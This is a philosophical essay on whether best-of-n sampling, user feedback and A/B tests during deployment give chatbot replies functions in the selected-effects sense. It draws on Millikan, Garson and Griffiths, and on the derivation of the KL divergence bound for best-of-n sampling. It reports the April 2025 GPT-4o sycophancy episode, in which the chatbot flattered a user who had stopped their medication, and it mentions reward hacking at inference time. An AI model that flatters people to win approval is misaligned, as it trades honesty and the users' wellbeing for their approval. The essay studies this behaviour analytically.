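# Whether selection during deployment gives AI outputs functions: best-of-n sampling, user feedback and A/B tests

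## What it means for an output to have a function, and why recent selection might fix it

A thing's function is what it is for, not everything it happens to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Philosophers of biology have argued for about fifty years over what separates functions from other effects, mostly with organs and animal behaviour in mind. The distinction also matters for the text that AI systems produce. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model that then ran its chatbot ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the chatbot had begun to gush. According to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), Reddit users compared how it answered people who said they had stopped taking their medication. One answer was "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey."

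That reply flatters its reader. It also fills a line or two of a screen and uses a little electricity, but nobody would call those effects its functions, so we need a way to tell whether the flattery is one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update pleased users in ways the company had not intended, and that the company began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after release. Flattery could still be the reply's function, since hearts have the function of pumping blood and nobody intended that either. The dominant view in the philosophy of biology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes, is that a thing's function comes from its history.

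### Functions and lucky accidents

The modern debate goes back to a 1973 article by Larry Wright. On his account, X has the function Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, takes this formula as the core of a growing consensus. Under the formula, a thing's usefulness is a lucky accident unless it helps to explain why the thing is there. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, gives the example of a bit of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. Working as a valve is not the dirt's function, since it doesn't explain why the dirt is there. The valves in human veins are there because they let blood through in only one direction, so that is their function.

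Wright's formula lets in too much, though. Picture a small rock in a fast stream with a larger rock resting on it. If the small rock did not hold up the large one, the water would carry it away. It is there because it holds up the large rock, yet holding up rocks is hardly what it is for. Godfrey-Smith, who adapts this case from Christopher Boorse, credits the philosopher Ruth Millikan with the repair: only members of a lineage, in which later items reproduce earlier ones, can have functions, and the "because" has to run through a process of selection. The rock has no ancestors, so it drops out. (Justin Garson has since argued that copying is dispensable, and that outlasting one's rivals in a population can be enough.)

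According to the selected-effects theory, an item's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier items of its kind. Garson's example is the zebra's stripes, which on the leading hypothesis deter biting flies. The stripes of ancestral zebras kept flies off, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, and this is part of the reason why zebras now have stripes. This explanation doesn't put an effect before its cause, because the effects of earlier zebras' stripes explain why later zebras have stripes.

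Because function depends on history, an item can have a function that it cannot perform. A diseased heart is still for pumping blood, which is why it counts as diseased rather than as a different sort of object. Millikan defended the historical account partly because theories based only on an item's present powers have trouble with items that have lost them. An item's function also does not depend on what anyone now thinks of it. Garson allows that minds can take part in the selection, as when people choose among tools, but present goals and values cannot change the function once the selection has happened. OpenAI's disavowal of the flattery therefore does little to show whether the flattery had a function.

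Biologists also use "function" in a sense that doesn't depend on origins. In Robert Cummins's analysis, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. Griffiths points out that this is permissive, since it makes housing flukes a function of the liver, relative to the body's capacity to die of a liver-fluke infestation. Flattery could easily have a function of this kind, such as helping a chatbot keep its customers, but that would not by itself explain why the chatbot flatters. The selected-effects theory concerns what philosophers call proper functions, which help explain why an item exists.

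Applying the theory to the reply about medication requires a history in which earlier flattering replies had some effect, and in which that effect is part of why the chatbot went on to flatter. OpenAI offered such a history. In an explanation that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", with the result that GPT-4o leaned towards supportive but insincere replies. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces another passage from the company, which mentions one source of such feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each reply. If the diagnosis is right, replies that pleased people won approval, and that approval is part of why later replies resembled them. Pleasing the user would then be the function of the flattery. The evidence, however, is a company's diagnosis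 of its own failed product rather than an experiment that isolates a cause. The diagnosis also concerns training. Whether events after training could give outputs functions in the same way depends on what sort of history the theory requires.

### Two definitions that look to the recent past

Karen Neander and Millikan, whose versions of the theory were the most influential by 1990, put no limit in their definitions on how long ago the selection took place. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths each added one in the early 1990s. Theories with this addition go by the name of modern-history theories: only selection in the recent past fixes an item's present function. Godfrey-Smith's definition of 1994, which Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, quotes in full, has five clauses. In plain words, and with the heart as the example, the function of an item is to do F if and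 only if:

1. The item belongs to a family. This heart belongs to the family of human hearts.
2. Members of the family are parts of biologically real systems of some type. Hearts are parts of human bodies.
3. Certain properties pass from member to member by copying. Hearts inherit their chambers and valves.
4. One reason why such items exist now is that past members succeeded under selection in the recent past, by adding to the fitness of the systems that contained them. Fitness is the capacity to survive and reproduce.
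5. Selection favoured those members because they did F, and they did F by having the copied properties. Hearts pump by means of their chambers and valves, and the pumping is what kept people alive.

The last clause excludes the heart's thumping noise. The same chambers and valves produce the thumping, and the hearts that thumped left descendants, but the thumping did not help anyone survive. For the flattering reply, F would be pleasing the user, and the copied properties would be the gushing style.

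Clauses 2 and 4 are harder to apply to a chatbot. A reply is not part of an organism, so anyone using the definition must replace the organism with something else, perhaps the model or the commercial product, and explain what its "fitness" is. That choice can change whether something counts as having a function. Griffiths describes genes that subvert cell division so that they end up in more than their share of sex cells. One of them persists even though it is disastrous for any animal that carries two copies. Because this effect on cell division does not help the animal, it gives the gene no function under clause 4 when the gene is treated as part of the animal. Griffiths, whose own definition leaves the type of system open, says the effect has a function relative to the gene itself.

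On Griffiths's definition, a trait has the proper function F in systems of a certain type if and only if a "proximal selective explanation" of why some of those systems now have the trait must cite F as part of what made the trait fit. The explanation only has to account for why the proportion with the trait is above zero, because a trait can acquire a function while becoming rarer. Griffiths illustrates this with a standard evolutionary model in which Doves retreat from any serious fight and Hawks attack. When a few Hawks appear in a population of Doves, they do well at first and the Doves decline. As Hawks multiply, they injure one another more often, and the decline stops at some mixture of the two. Doves persist because they avoid injury, so avoiding injury is a function of Dove behaviour, even though the behaviour acquired that function while it was becoming rarer.

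An explanation is "proximal" if the selection acted recently, meaning within the last "evolutionarily significant" period. Griffiths measures this period by variation instead of years. It lasts long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, enough variants should have arisen for a useless trait to decay. For example, when a fish population moves into a dark cave, mutations that damage the eye no longer harm the fish, and in time the eyes shrink. Once the fish have gone without any benefit from sight for as long as such decay normally takes, seeing is no longer the function of their eyes. This happens sooner when mutations are frequent and the population is large. If harmful mutations happened not to arise, Griffiths holds that the trait keeps its function, provided selection would have removed them at the normal rate. Godfrey-Smith leaves "recent" undefined.

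Griffiths also applied his theory outside biology. Suppose that toolmakers try out various shapes for a tool, that one shape balances better than the rest, and that people copy it more often until everyone uses it. Griffiths holds that the function of the shape is to balance the tool, even if no one ever realises that this is why it spread. He expected other selection processes to produce functions too, such as the one by which the immune system builds up its antibodies, and wrote that "wherever there is selection, there is teleology". His toolmaker example resembles the case of GPT-4o, because people can repeatedly favour a style of reply without noticing what they like about it.

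### Why the selection should be recent

Godfrey-Smith restricts functions to recent selection mainly because traits change their use. Feathers may have first spread because they kept animals warm, and only later have served for flight. Some biologists reject that account, but it remains possible, and if the original selection determined function, a falcon's wing feathers might be for warmth. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, and the organs some eels use to stun their prey may have begun as organs for sensing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the example of penguins' flippers, which descend from limbs that selection shaped for flying but are no longer for that. Biologists also know little about what selection favoured in the remote past and can infer more about what it has favoured recently.

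The worry about ignorance is weaker for language models, because a developer can keep a record of the text a model trained on and the scores its replies received, whereas no one kept a record of the first feathers. The worry about changed use applies just as much. For example, a developer may train a model to sound warm so that nervous users will ask their questions, and find a year later that the warmth mainly keeps people talking.

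Another reason to tie function to recent selection comes from how biologists sort their questions. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a behaviour: what mechanism causes it, what its present function is, how it evolved and how it develops in the individual. If a trait's function is its selective history, the questions about function and evolution seem to become the same. Godfrey-Smith separates them by dividing the history. An evolutionary explanation covers how the trait first became established, and a functional explanation covers what has maintained it recently. Schwartz finds this distinction not very impressive, though he thinks biology may need nothing stronger. This reason for recency rests on the habits of one profession, and it would be odd if they settled anything about chatbots. Still, it makes sense to ask why a model first came to flatter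 users and, separately, why it still does.

Griffiths stresses another reason to require recent selection, which is that traits can become vestigial. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999) explains that the human appendix evolved because it housed bacteria that broke down cellulose, and people no longer need it for that. Biologists treat vestigial organs as the standard example of parts without a function, but a theory that accepts selection from any date implies that the appendix is still for digesting cellulose. A vestige can also remain in full working order. Griffiths cites Darwin on the baring of teeth, which in certain primates began as preparation for a bite and later came to express anger. In humans it only expresses anger, so it is vestigial with respect to biting. Buildings have vestiges too, such as the details of classical stone architecture that derive from construction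 in wood. This reason for requiring recent selection transfers to AI more easily than the others. Training can leave a model with a stock phrase or a habit of apology that once earned a reward and that nothing has favoured since, and it seems wrong to insist that the habit is still for whatever once earned the reward.

Not everyone accepts the restriction. Schwartz himself thinks that recent usefulness is enough, so long as there was selection at some time. But if the restriction holds, the order of events in a model's history matters a great deal.

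### The life of a language model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. In pre-training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, but it makes a poor assistant.

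Post-training turns it into one. Willison's commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which borrows OpenAI's title, quotes the company's outline of the procedure. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the base model further on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people. Reinforcement learning follows. In its classic form, people choose which of two replies they prefer, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores replies by how much people are expected to like them. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also add other signals, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

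When the training run ends, the developer freezes the model's weights. What a user types affects the next reply but doesn't change the weights, which are the same for every user of that version. The replies still vary because the software usually picks each word partly at random from those the model rates as likely, so the same question can get a gushing answer on one try and a sober one on the next. Developers run checks before release. For GPT-4o, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, lists standard benchmarks, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations, and trials on a small set of real users that measured time spent and thumbs up or down. Developers usually keep updating a model after release, and by May 2025 the GPT-4o in ChatGPT had been through five major updates.

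Sorting continues after the model's weights are frozen, in three main ways. In best-of-n sampling, software draws several replies from the model, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Through user feedback, people sort replies themselves when they ask for a new reply to replace one they dislike or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In an A/B test, the company gives randomly chosen users different versions of the system, compares how the groups behave, and keeps the version that did better on the company's chosen measure. All three can be called "deployment-time selection", though the name leaves open whether any of them is the kind of selection that gives functions.

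If some of the sorting during deployment is selection, it comes after pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and on a modern-history theory later selection can give an item a function that earlier selection did not. Suppose training favoured warm replies because they helped people understand the answer, but after release the warm replies that are selected are the ones that make users feel clever. The function of the warmth might then be to flatter people, although no phase of training selected it for that, much as feathers that once kept an animal warm are now for flight. But "recent" might also include the training, which in a new model may have finished only weeks before. Griffiths's measure of recency doesn't quickly settle the question, because it depends on the supply of variants, and between updates a frozen model produces no new variants of its weights but produces new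 variants of its replies whenever a user asks it to try again.

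## What a process must do to count as selection that gives functions

People and software can sort those new replies, but much sorting gives nothing a function. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, yet most philosophers deny that a rock's hardness is for resisting waves. They disagree about why. The dispute is about which item a process sorts, whether the items are rivals, whether anything copies the winners, and whether the effect in question caused the sorting. Each of these points can be used to check a process, but the theories set different standards, so a process can pass a check under one theory and fail it under another.

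### The item

Suppose a chatbot shows a woman two comments on her short story, one full of praise and one cool, and she keeps the first. The thing selected could be that comment, comments of its kind, the model's disposition to praise, or the whole version of the model that wrote it.

The single comment beat one rival and stayed in the conversation because its reader clicked to keep it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, holds that an item gets a function of its own only by being descended, through copying, from earlier items that had the effect, so on her account the click gives the comment no such function. Garson holds that outlasting a rival can be enough, so he could say that the comment acquired the function of pleasing its reader when she kept it. Even on his view, her click could not have given the comment that function when she first read it, because she had not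 yet clicked.

Whether selection gives a function to a model's praise for users' writing depends on whether that praise exists, or is as common as it is, because earlier praise pleased people. While the model's weights stay frozen, a user's click approving the praise does not change the next writer's chance of getting praise. The click cannot explain why the model keeps writing praise unless the company does something with it.

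The model's disposition to praise is another kind of item. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out the philosopher Nicholas Shea's list of processes that can stabilise a disposition. A disposition can last because natural selection favours it, because it helps to keep a single organism or system going, or because feedback teaches the system to keep it. A pleased reader could stabilise the disposition to praise through feedback, but only once someone trains the model on her choice. She could also stabilise it by helping to keep the model in service, if the company keeps whichever model pleases its customers.

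In that last case, the item selected is the whole version. When a company keeps one version and withdraws another, it keeps all of the winner's traits, including its tendency to praise, its spelling and its knowledge of chess. The version's survival does not show which of these traits influenced the decision.

The verdicts differ because sorting explains some facts about a group but not others. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, retells the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a class that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read. It doesn't explain why Sam can read, which is because his father helped him with his first book. Garson likewise thinks that natural selection explains why zebras in general have stripes, but doubts that it explains why a particular zebra has them. Others disagree, and Luque finds a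 recent argument for their side very convincing. The woman's habit of keeping praise can explain why the comments she has saved are full of it, but that doesn't explain why the model writes so much of it. Sorting can give an item a function only if it helps to explain the item's presence or frequency.

### Rivals in a population

The beach example is hardest for Garson's theory to handle. The theory allows a thing to gain a function by outlasting others, without any copying, and the hard rocks seem to meet that condition. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, answers that selection happens only within a population, whose members affect one another's chances. Scattered rocks aren't a population, because how fast one rock erodes makes no difference to the rest.

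The philosopher Karen Neander changed the case by piling up the rocks, so that the waves rub them together and the hard ones help to grind down the soft. In reply, Garson borrowed a measure called linkage, which is the number of pairs whose members affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks stacked in a pyramid make 45 possible pairs, but only 18 touch, so the linkage is 18/45, or 0.4. Linkage is nearly perfect among the nerve connections in a newborn rat's muscles. Several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre at birth, but only one does two weeks later. The connections compete for a single place, so one can succeed only if all the others fail.

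Critics soon described cases in which rocks have high linkage. Brandon Conley imagined a machine that shakes a container of rocks so hard that they all keep colliding. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, pointed out that in a pile of three rocks each can touch both of the others, which gives a linkage of 1. Peter Schulte proposed also requiring competition, in which one item lowers another's chances by doing what improves its own. Rocks don't compete in this sense, because a hard rock that grinds a soft one gains nothing and wears itself down too.

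Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, accepts much of Schulte's point but finds the wording too loose. Under that wording, an animal that fouls a pool while drinking would count as competing with every animal that drinks there afterwards. On Garson's revised definition, a population is a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing because each one's use of a common resource affects the others' ability to use it. The effect can be a help or a hindrance.

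The two comments on the short story fit this definition fairly well because they compete for one place in a conversation. A comment for her and a comment for a stranger in another city do not obviously compete for anything. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, read the definition as also requiring that rivals exist at the same time. They were asking whether ecosystems can be rivals in this sense, and one of their cases is the gradual replacement of ecosystems dominated by conifers and their relatives with ecosystems dominated by flowering plants. If the old species disappeared one at a time as new ones moved in, the two ecosystems never existed at the same time and never competed as wholes. Similarly, if a company withdraws one version of a model before it releases the next, the two versions may not have competed.

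Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, thinks it is a mistake to try to exclude the rocks. Biologists have no agreed concept of a population, and many recognise selection among things that don't interact. Two plants at the edge of a desert can differ in how well they withstand drought without affecting each other. Two strains of bacteria can divide at different speeds in a broth with more food than either needs, and the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin counted that as natural selection. The simplest textbook models of selection also leave out interaction. Bourrat concludes that a rock's hardness does have the function of resisting erosion, but that this function is weak and uninteresting. He suggests that functions come in degrees, which one might measure by how much adaptation the selection has produced.

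Garson replies to both parts of this objection. He argues that a definition of function should fit what biologists treat as having functions, and they don't think a rock has malfunctioned when it crumbles. He also argues that his notion of a population isn't arbitrary, because interaction is a fact about the world, whereas "the wolves of Idaho" are a group only because of where people drew the state's border. The point about wolves seems right, but it does little to solve the problem with the bacteria. It is hard to believe that whatever makes one strain divide faster would have no function until the food began to run short, as Garson's definition implies.

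Roloff raises a different difficulty, using one of Garson's examples. An octopus has a nerve cell that responds to crabs and connects to two others, one of which triggers attack and the other retreat. The octopus attacks a crab and gets hurt, and the pain inhibits the connection that led to attack. Garson wants to say that the remaining connection has the function of making the octopus retreat, because that is how it outlasted the other. But the connection dies if the octopus dies, so anything that competes with the octopus also threatens the connection. The population then grows to include other octopuses and their nerve cells. Many connections in that larger population lasted longer than this one and many did not, so the contest between the original two connections no longer explains why this one survived.

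Garson's 2024 definition came after Roloff's article and excludes some of his other cases, such as predators and their prey, because they are not of the same type. It is less clear whether the definition excludes the nerve cells of rival octopuses, which are of the same type and depend on the same crabs. A similar problem would arise if someone treated all the replies a company's computers produce in a day as one population because they share processing power. A claim about rivalry is much easier to assess when it specifies a narrow resource, such as a single place on a screen or a share of the users, and shows that one item's gain was another's loss.

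Millikan's definition is less demanding here, since it requires the items to vary but not to compete. As Roloff sets out the full definition, there must be a set of items that includes the present item's ancestors and other things that lack the ancestors' distinguishing character. Across that set, having the character must correlate with producing the effect, and must do so because the character helps to produce it.

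### Copies and survivors

Millikan sets a strict requirement for copying. Roughly, an item has a function of its own if it originated as a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that produced some effect partly because of the copied properties, and if it exists because they produced that effect. Roloff explains Millikan's test for a copy as follows: if the relevant features of the original had been different, those of the copy would have been different in the same way. A photocopy passes this test, but a man's left arm is not a copy of his parents' left arms, since he would still have been born with one if both parents had lost theirs in childhood. Genes do pass, and arms and hearts belong to families indirectly, because copied genes build them in performing the same function each time.

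By this test, installing a model's weights on a second computer makes a copy, so versions of a model have real lineages. Replies mostly don't, because if yesterday's gushing reply to one user had been curt, today's reply to another user would still be the same, as long as the weights were frozen. One exception is when a developer trains the model on yesterday's reply, since a different reply would have produced different weights. The other is within a single conversation, where the model takes in its own earlier replies along with the user's messages, so an early gushing answer can make later ones gush.

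Biologists set a similar requirement for natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, at least some of the variation in a population must be heritable. Bourrat quotes Lewontin's three well-known conditions: individuals vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. He then shows that a population can meet all three and still not change. For example, a population might start with two small individuals and one tall one. One small individual has a single small offspring, the other has none, and the tall one has two offspring, one tall and one small. Selection favored the tall individual, but imperfect inheritance cancelled the effect, so the next generation again has two small members and one tall.

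A frozen model restores the rejected kinds of output even more thoroughly. However many gushing replies users discard, it keeps producing them at the same rate.

Garson thinks the demand for copying is a prejudice, and his main evidence comes from the brain. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived kittens of sight in one eye from birth. Over the next few months most of the nerve cells in the kittens' visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and they still did not respond to the deprived eye after it could see again. When a kitten lost the use of both eyes, however, its cells remained as responsive to both eyes as before, so disuse alone could not explain the change. The researchers inferred that connections from the working eye displace connections from the other one.

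These connections between nerve cells, called synapses, do not reproduce, but some survive and others are lost. A certain cell in the kitten's brain connects only with cells that serve the open eye because those connections carry visual information. This explanation has the same form as "zebras have stripes because stripes keep off flies", and Garson concludes that carrying visual information is the function of the surviving synapse.

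His general argument is one of parity. People accept the selected-effects theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why an item is there and allows for malfunction. Selection among synapses does all of this without copying, so anyone who accepts the theory for those reasons should drop the requirement. This gives the generalized selected-effects theory: a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more than others in a population, or to last longer than they did. There still has to be a contest. Neuroscientists have a principle, Hebb's rule, that cells which often fire together become more strongly connected. Garson denies that this creates functions by itself, since one connection can grow stronger without any other losing out. (A language model's dispositions are not like that. The probabilities of its possible replies to a message must add up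 to one, so training cannot make one reply more likely without making some others less so.)

The theory also gives a simple account of learning by trial and error. An animal tries several behaviours, one of them brings food, and the animal repeats that one. Millikan counts the repetitions as copies of earlier behaviour. Garson finds it more natural to say that one disposition outlasted the others, but his theory doesn't depend on which description is right. Nor does it depend on whether training a model on ratings copies a well-rated reply or preserves the disposition that produced it, which is hard to tell.

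Roloff doubts that lasting and reproducing belong in one theory. Copying can spread a trait through a population. Without copying, one sort of item can gain on another only if the population shrinks, so survival explains why an individual is still around but not how its trait became common. The survivor also keeps nearly all of its properties, so it is odd to say that selection favoured one of them. Roloff allows that there may be functions based on survival, but regards them as borderline. Bourrat still calls survival alone selection, but concedes that it cannot build up complexity in the way that produced hearts and eyes, which evolved because each improvement could multiply and become the starting point for the next.

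Requiring copying still lets in some absurd cases, so keeping rocks and the like from having functions is a weaker reason for the requirement than it looks. Some clay crystals probably multiply and vary in ways that meet the usual conditions for natural selection, yet nobody thinks that a crystal has malfunctioned when it fails to split. Garson also cites a fanciful machine that duplicates ball bearings. Smooth bearings fall into its gaps more often than rough ones, so most bearings end up smooth, but their smoothness has no function.

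Another critic, Harriet Fagerberg, objects that the generalized theory can give one trait two conflicting functions. For example, evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, while an individual's experience may give it the function of pursuing cocaine instead. Garson accepts this result and adds that the traditional theory also allows conflicting functions, because selection can act at several levels. In water striders, a type of insect, sexual aggression may help an individual male while harming his group.

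Garson has the stronger argument about the kitten, because it would be strange to say that the surviving synapse has a function only if something had copied it. But the synapse keeps carrying signals long after its rival has gone, while a reply that someone reads once and closes barely lasts, and keeping it does not make the next reply more like it. So the theory is most promising for things that stay in use, such as a disposition or a version. When it applies to a single reply, it gives a function only to that reply.

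### Selection for an effect

Even when items compete and are copied, a process can favour an item for the wrong reason. Sober illustrated the difference between selection of and selection for with a child's toy, which Luque describes. The toy contains balls of various sizes and several platforms whose holes get narrower from top to bottom. Balls of the same size happen to be the same colour, and the smallest are green. When the toy is shaken, only the green balls reach the bottom. The toy has selected the green balls, but it selected them for their small size rather than their colour.

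Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it do better on average than individuals that lack it. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes them to do better, and this is the kind that matters for functions. The heart's thumping noise goes along with pumping as green goes along with smallness.

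Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that when two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot favour one over the other because nature, unlike a breeder, has no mind in which to single one out. Sober answers that Fodor's own account of the toy concedes the point. Fodor described it as a filter with round holes that lets round red marbles through and stops square ones of another colour. He admitted that the filter's structure makes it select for shape rather than colour, since round green marbles would also have gone through. If a toy's mechanism can settle which trait is selected for, so can mechanisms in nature. Biologists often have excellent evidence, for instance, that farm pests underwent selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT.

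Researchers could investigate a chatbot in the same way as the toy. Suppose that the praising comment on the short story was longer than the cool one, and that praise and length nearly always go together. A record of people's choices would then fit selection for praise and selection for length equally well. To find out which it was, researchers would have to show people short praise and long criticism, just as they might drop a large green ball and a small red one into the toy.

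Luque objects that the toy makes selection look like a filter. In his computer model, each generation a blue ball makes two copies of itself and a red ball makes one, and no ball disappears. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. Since the balls are all the same size, the selection is for colour and not for size. The distinction between selection *for* and selection *of* therefore doesn't depend on anything being discarded, so it can apply when a company shifts users towards one version of a model without withdrawing the other.

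The toy also differs from the cases that give functions in that it sorts balls by a property they have before they do anything. A function is an effect, and an effect has to happen before it can cause anything. This is the first condition in Roloff's statement of Millikan's definition, which requires that certain ancestors of the item actually produced the effect. Suppose a factory inspector throws out can openers with dull blades before anyone has used them. The inspector keeps the sharp ones because they will probably open cans, but the cans they go on to open play no part in the decision. Cans opened by *earlier* openers might have played a part, if experience with those openers taught the inspector what to look for. The same is true of software that scores comments before anybody reads them, so nobody can tell what it selects for without knowing how it acquired its standard.

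Dussault and Bouchard consider what this implies for things that have not yet proved useful. In Samoa, many trees depend on fruit-eating bats and birds to spread their seeds. After cyclones and fires damaged the forests in the early 1990s, one bat species declined by 90 per cent and another by less than 10 per cent. Animals that had previously played a smaller part took over seed dispersal. On Garson's theory, a species that had never yet contributed would have no function in the forest, and would acquire one only after it had contributed for long enough to help explain its own presence. An ecologist may want to say instead that such a species had a function all along, as a reserve.

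Dussault and Bouchard count the theory's focus on the past against using it in ecology, where people mostly want to know what will keep a forest going. But someone who asks why a chatbot flatters its users wants to know how the flattery arose, and a backward-looking theory is the right kind for that question. Under such a theory, a new style of reply has no function of its own when it first appears, however well it later works.

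### Functions for new things

Almost every long chatbot reply is a new sequence of words. If an item needed ancestors just like it to have a function, hardly any reply would have one. Millikan accepts verdicts of this kind. She says that if a cosmic accident produced an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would not have the function of circulating blood, because it would have no history. But a chatbot's reply comes from a device with a history of its own, and she allows a new item to take a function from the device that made it. She calls this a derived function.

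Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains the idea with Millikan's example of a chameleon. If the mechanism that colours the chameleon's skin evolved as camouflage, it has a relational function, which is to make the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on rather than to produce any particular colour. On a background new to chameleons, the mechanism is supposed to produce a pattern that no chameleon has had before. That pattern has no ancestors, but it has the function of hiding the animal from predators, because the mechanism hides the animal by means of the patterns it produces.

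For a product to have a derived function, three conditions must hold:

1. The device that made it has the function of making such products and also has some further function.
2. The device performs the further function by first making the product.
3. The device made this product in roughly the way in which such devices made their products when they succeeded in the past.

A honeybee's dance meets all three. The mechanism behind the dance has the function of producing movements that correspond to the location of nectar and thereby sending other bees there. So a dance that points to a new patch of flowers in the south-east has the derived function of sending bees south-east, even if no bee has danced it before.

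A language model could work in much the same way. Suppose training favoured it because it satisfied users by producing replies that suited whatever they asked. When a baker asks about a loaf that failed to rise, the reply may be entirely new, but it will still have the derived function of satisfying the baker. The second condition limits which functions the reply inherits. If the company also chose the model because it was cheap to run, that would not make saving money a function of the reply, since the model does not save money by writing it.

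A derived function is the easiest kind for a new reply to have, because the reply itself doesn't need to be selected. Its function comes from the selection that shaped the device producing it. Roloff notes that if the device has no function, its products have no derived functions either. If something sorts the replies afterwards, it matters whether the sorter is part of the device that produces them or a separate process that acts on finished replies.

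Millikan's supporters can also use derived functions to answer the kitten example. Natural selection presumably gave the brain a mechanism for fitting its connections to experience, so the surviving synapse can take its function from that mechanism without having any copies. Garson accepts that such functions exist but finds this a convoluted way to reach a result that his theory gives directly. Roloff replies that derived functions are not optional, because once a device has the function of producing something that fits its circumstances, describing the product's derived function only restates what the device is for in that case.

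The two approaches give different results when a selecting mechanism goes wrong. Normally a rewarding experience releases dopamine, which strengthens the brain connections that led to the reward. Nicotine and alcohol trigger this release whether or not anything good has happened. Garson and David Papineau argue that the resulting habit has the function of seeking the drug, and that this is not a derived function. Roloff replies that the habit still has derived functions, because it only has to be produced in approximately the normal way. Millikan needs the same allowance to count a malformed heart as a heart. A language model whose training rewarded flattery because a reward model overrated it would raise the same problem. The flattery might have the function of getting high scores, or it might have a derived function of helping people, which it fails to perform. It can have the derived function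 only if the training process itself has the function of producing models that help.

### The four checks

1. **The item.** Say whether the process sorts single replies, kinds of reply, dispositions or whole versions. The sorting must help to explain why that item is there or how common it is.
2. **Rivals.** Look for variation, and for a resource that the items contend for. Garson requires both. Millikan requires only variation, and Bourrat would grant a weak function where nothing interacts.
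3. **Copying.** Find out whether the process makes more of the winners or only keeps them. Millikan requires copies, while Garson accepts survival.
4. **The effect.** Establish that the effect happened before the sorting and caused it. If a new item fails here, it may still have a derived function, provided that the device which made it already has a suitable function.

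## Judging best-of-n sampling against a reward model

The company that runs the chatbot could improve its comments on the woman's short story without retraining the model. It could use best-of-n sampling to choose among several drafts from the generator, the language model that writes the replies. This method is attractive because extra drafts cost far less than retraining. It is also a clear case to examine because the whole process takes place within one exchange and leaves the generator unchanged.

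### How the procedure works

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Draw n replies to the same message from the generator, each independently of the others.
2. Have the reward model give each reply a score.
3. Show the reply with the highest score and discard the rest.

A softer version replaces the last step with a weighted lottery. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a candidate with score r a chance of being chosen proportional to e^(λr), where λ sets how much the scores matter. If three comments score 1, 2 and 3, their chances are 9, 24 and 67 per cent when λ is 1. When λ is 2, the highest-scoring comment's chance rises to 87 per cent. When λ is 0, all candidates have the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n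 sampling. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, divides the score by λ, so in that paper a smaller λ favours high scores more strongly.

### How far selection shifts the replies

Researchers usually measure the effect of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each reply, they divide its probability of reaching the screen with selection by its probability without selection, take the logarithm, and average the result over the replies that people see. The answer is zero if selection makes no difference, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is at most

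log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives about 0.64 nats for n = 4 (1.386 − 0.75) and about 1.84 nats for n = 16 (2.773 − 0.938).

The formula follows from the ranks of the replies. Let u be the share of the generator's possible replies that score below a given one. To be shown, that reply must be one of the n draws and outscore the other n − 1, so selection makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely to appear. Among selected replies, the average logarithm of u is −1/n, so the average logarithm of n × u^(n−1) is log n − (n − 1)/n.

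This reasoning assumes that the generator almost never writes the same reply twice. Many researchers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. If a generator can write just two replies, each half the time, selection can at most double the better one's share, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), however large n is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same upper bound, and bounds for other measures of the shift.

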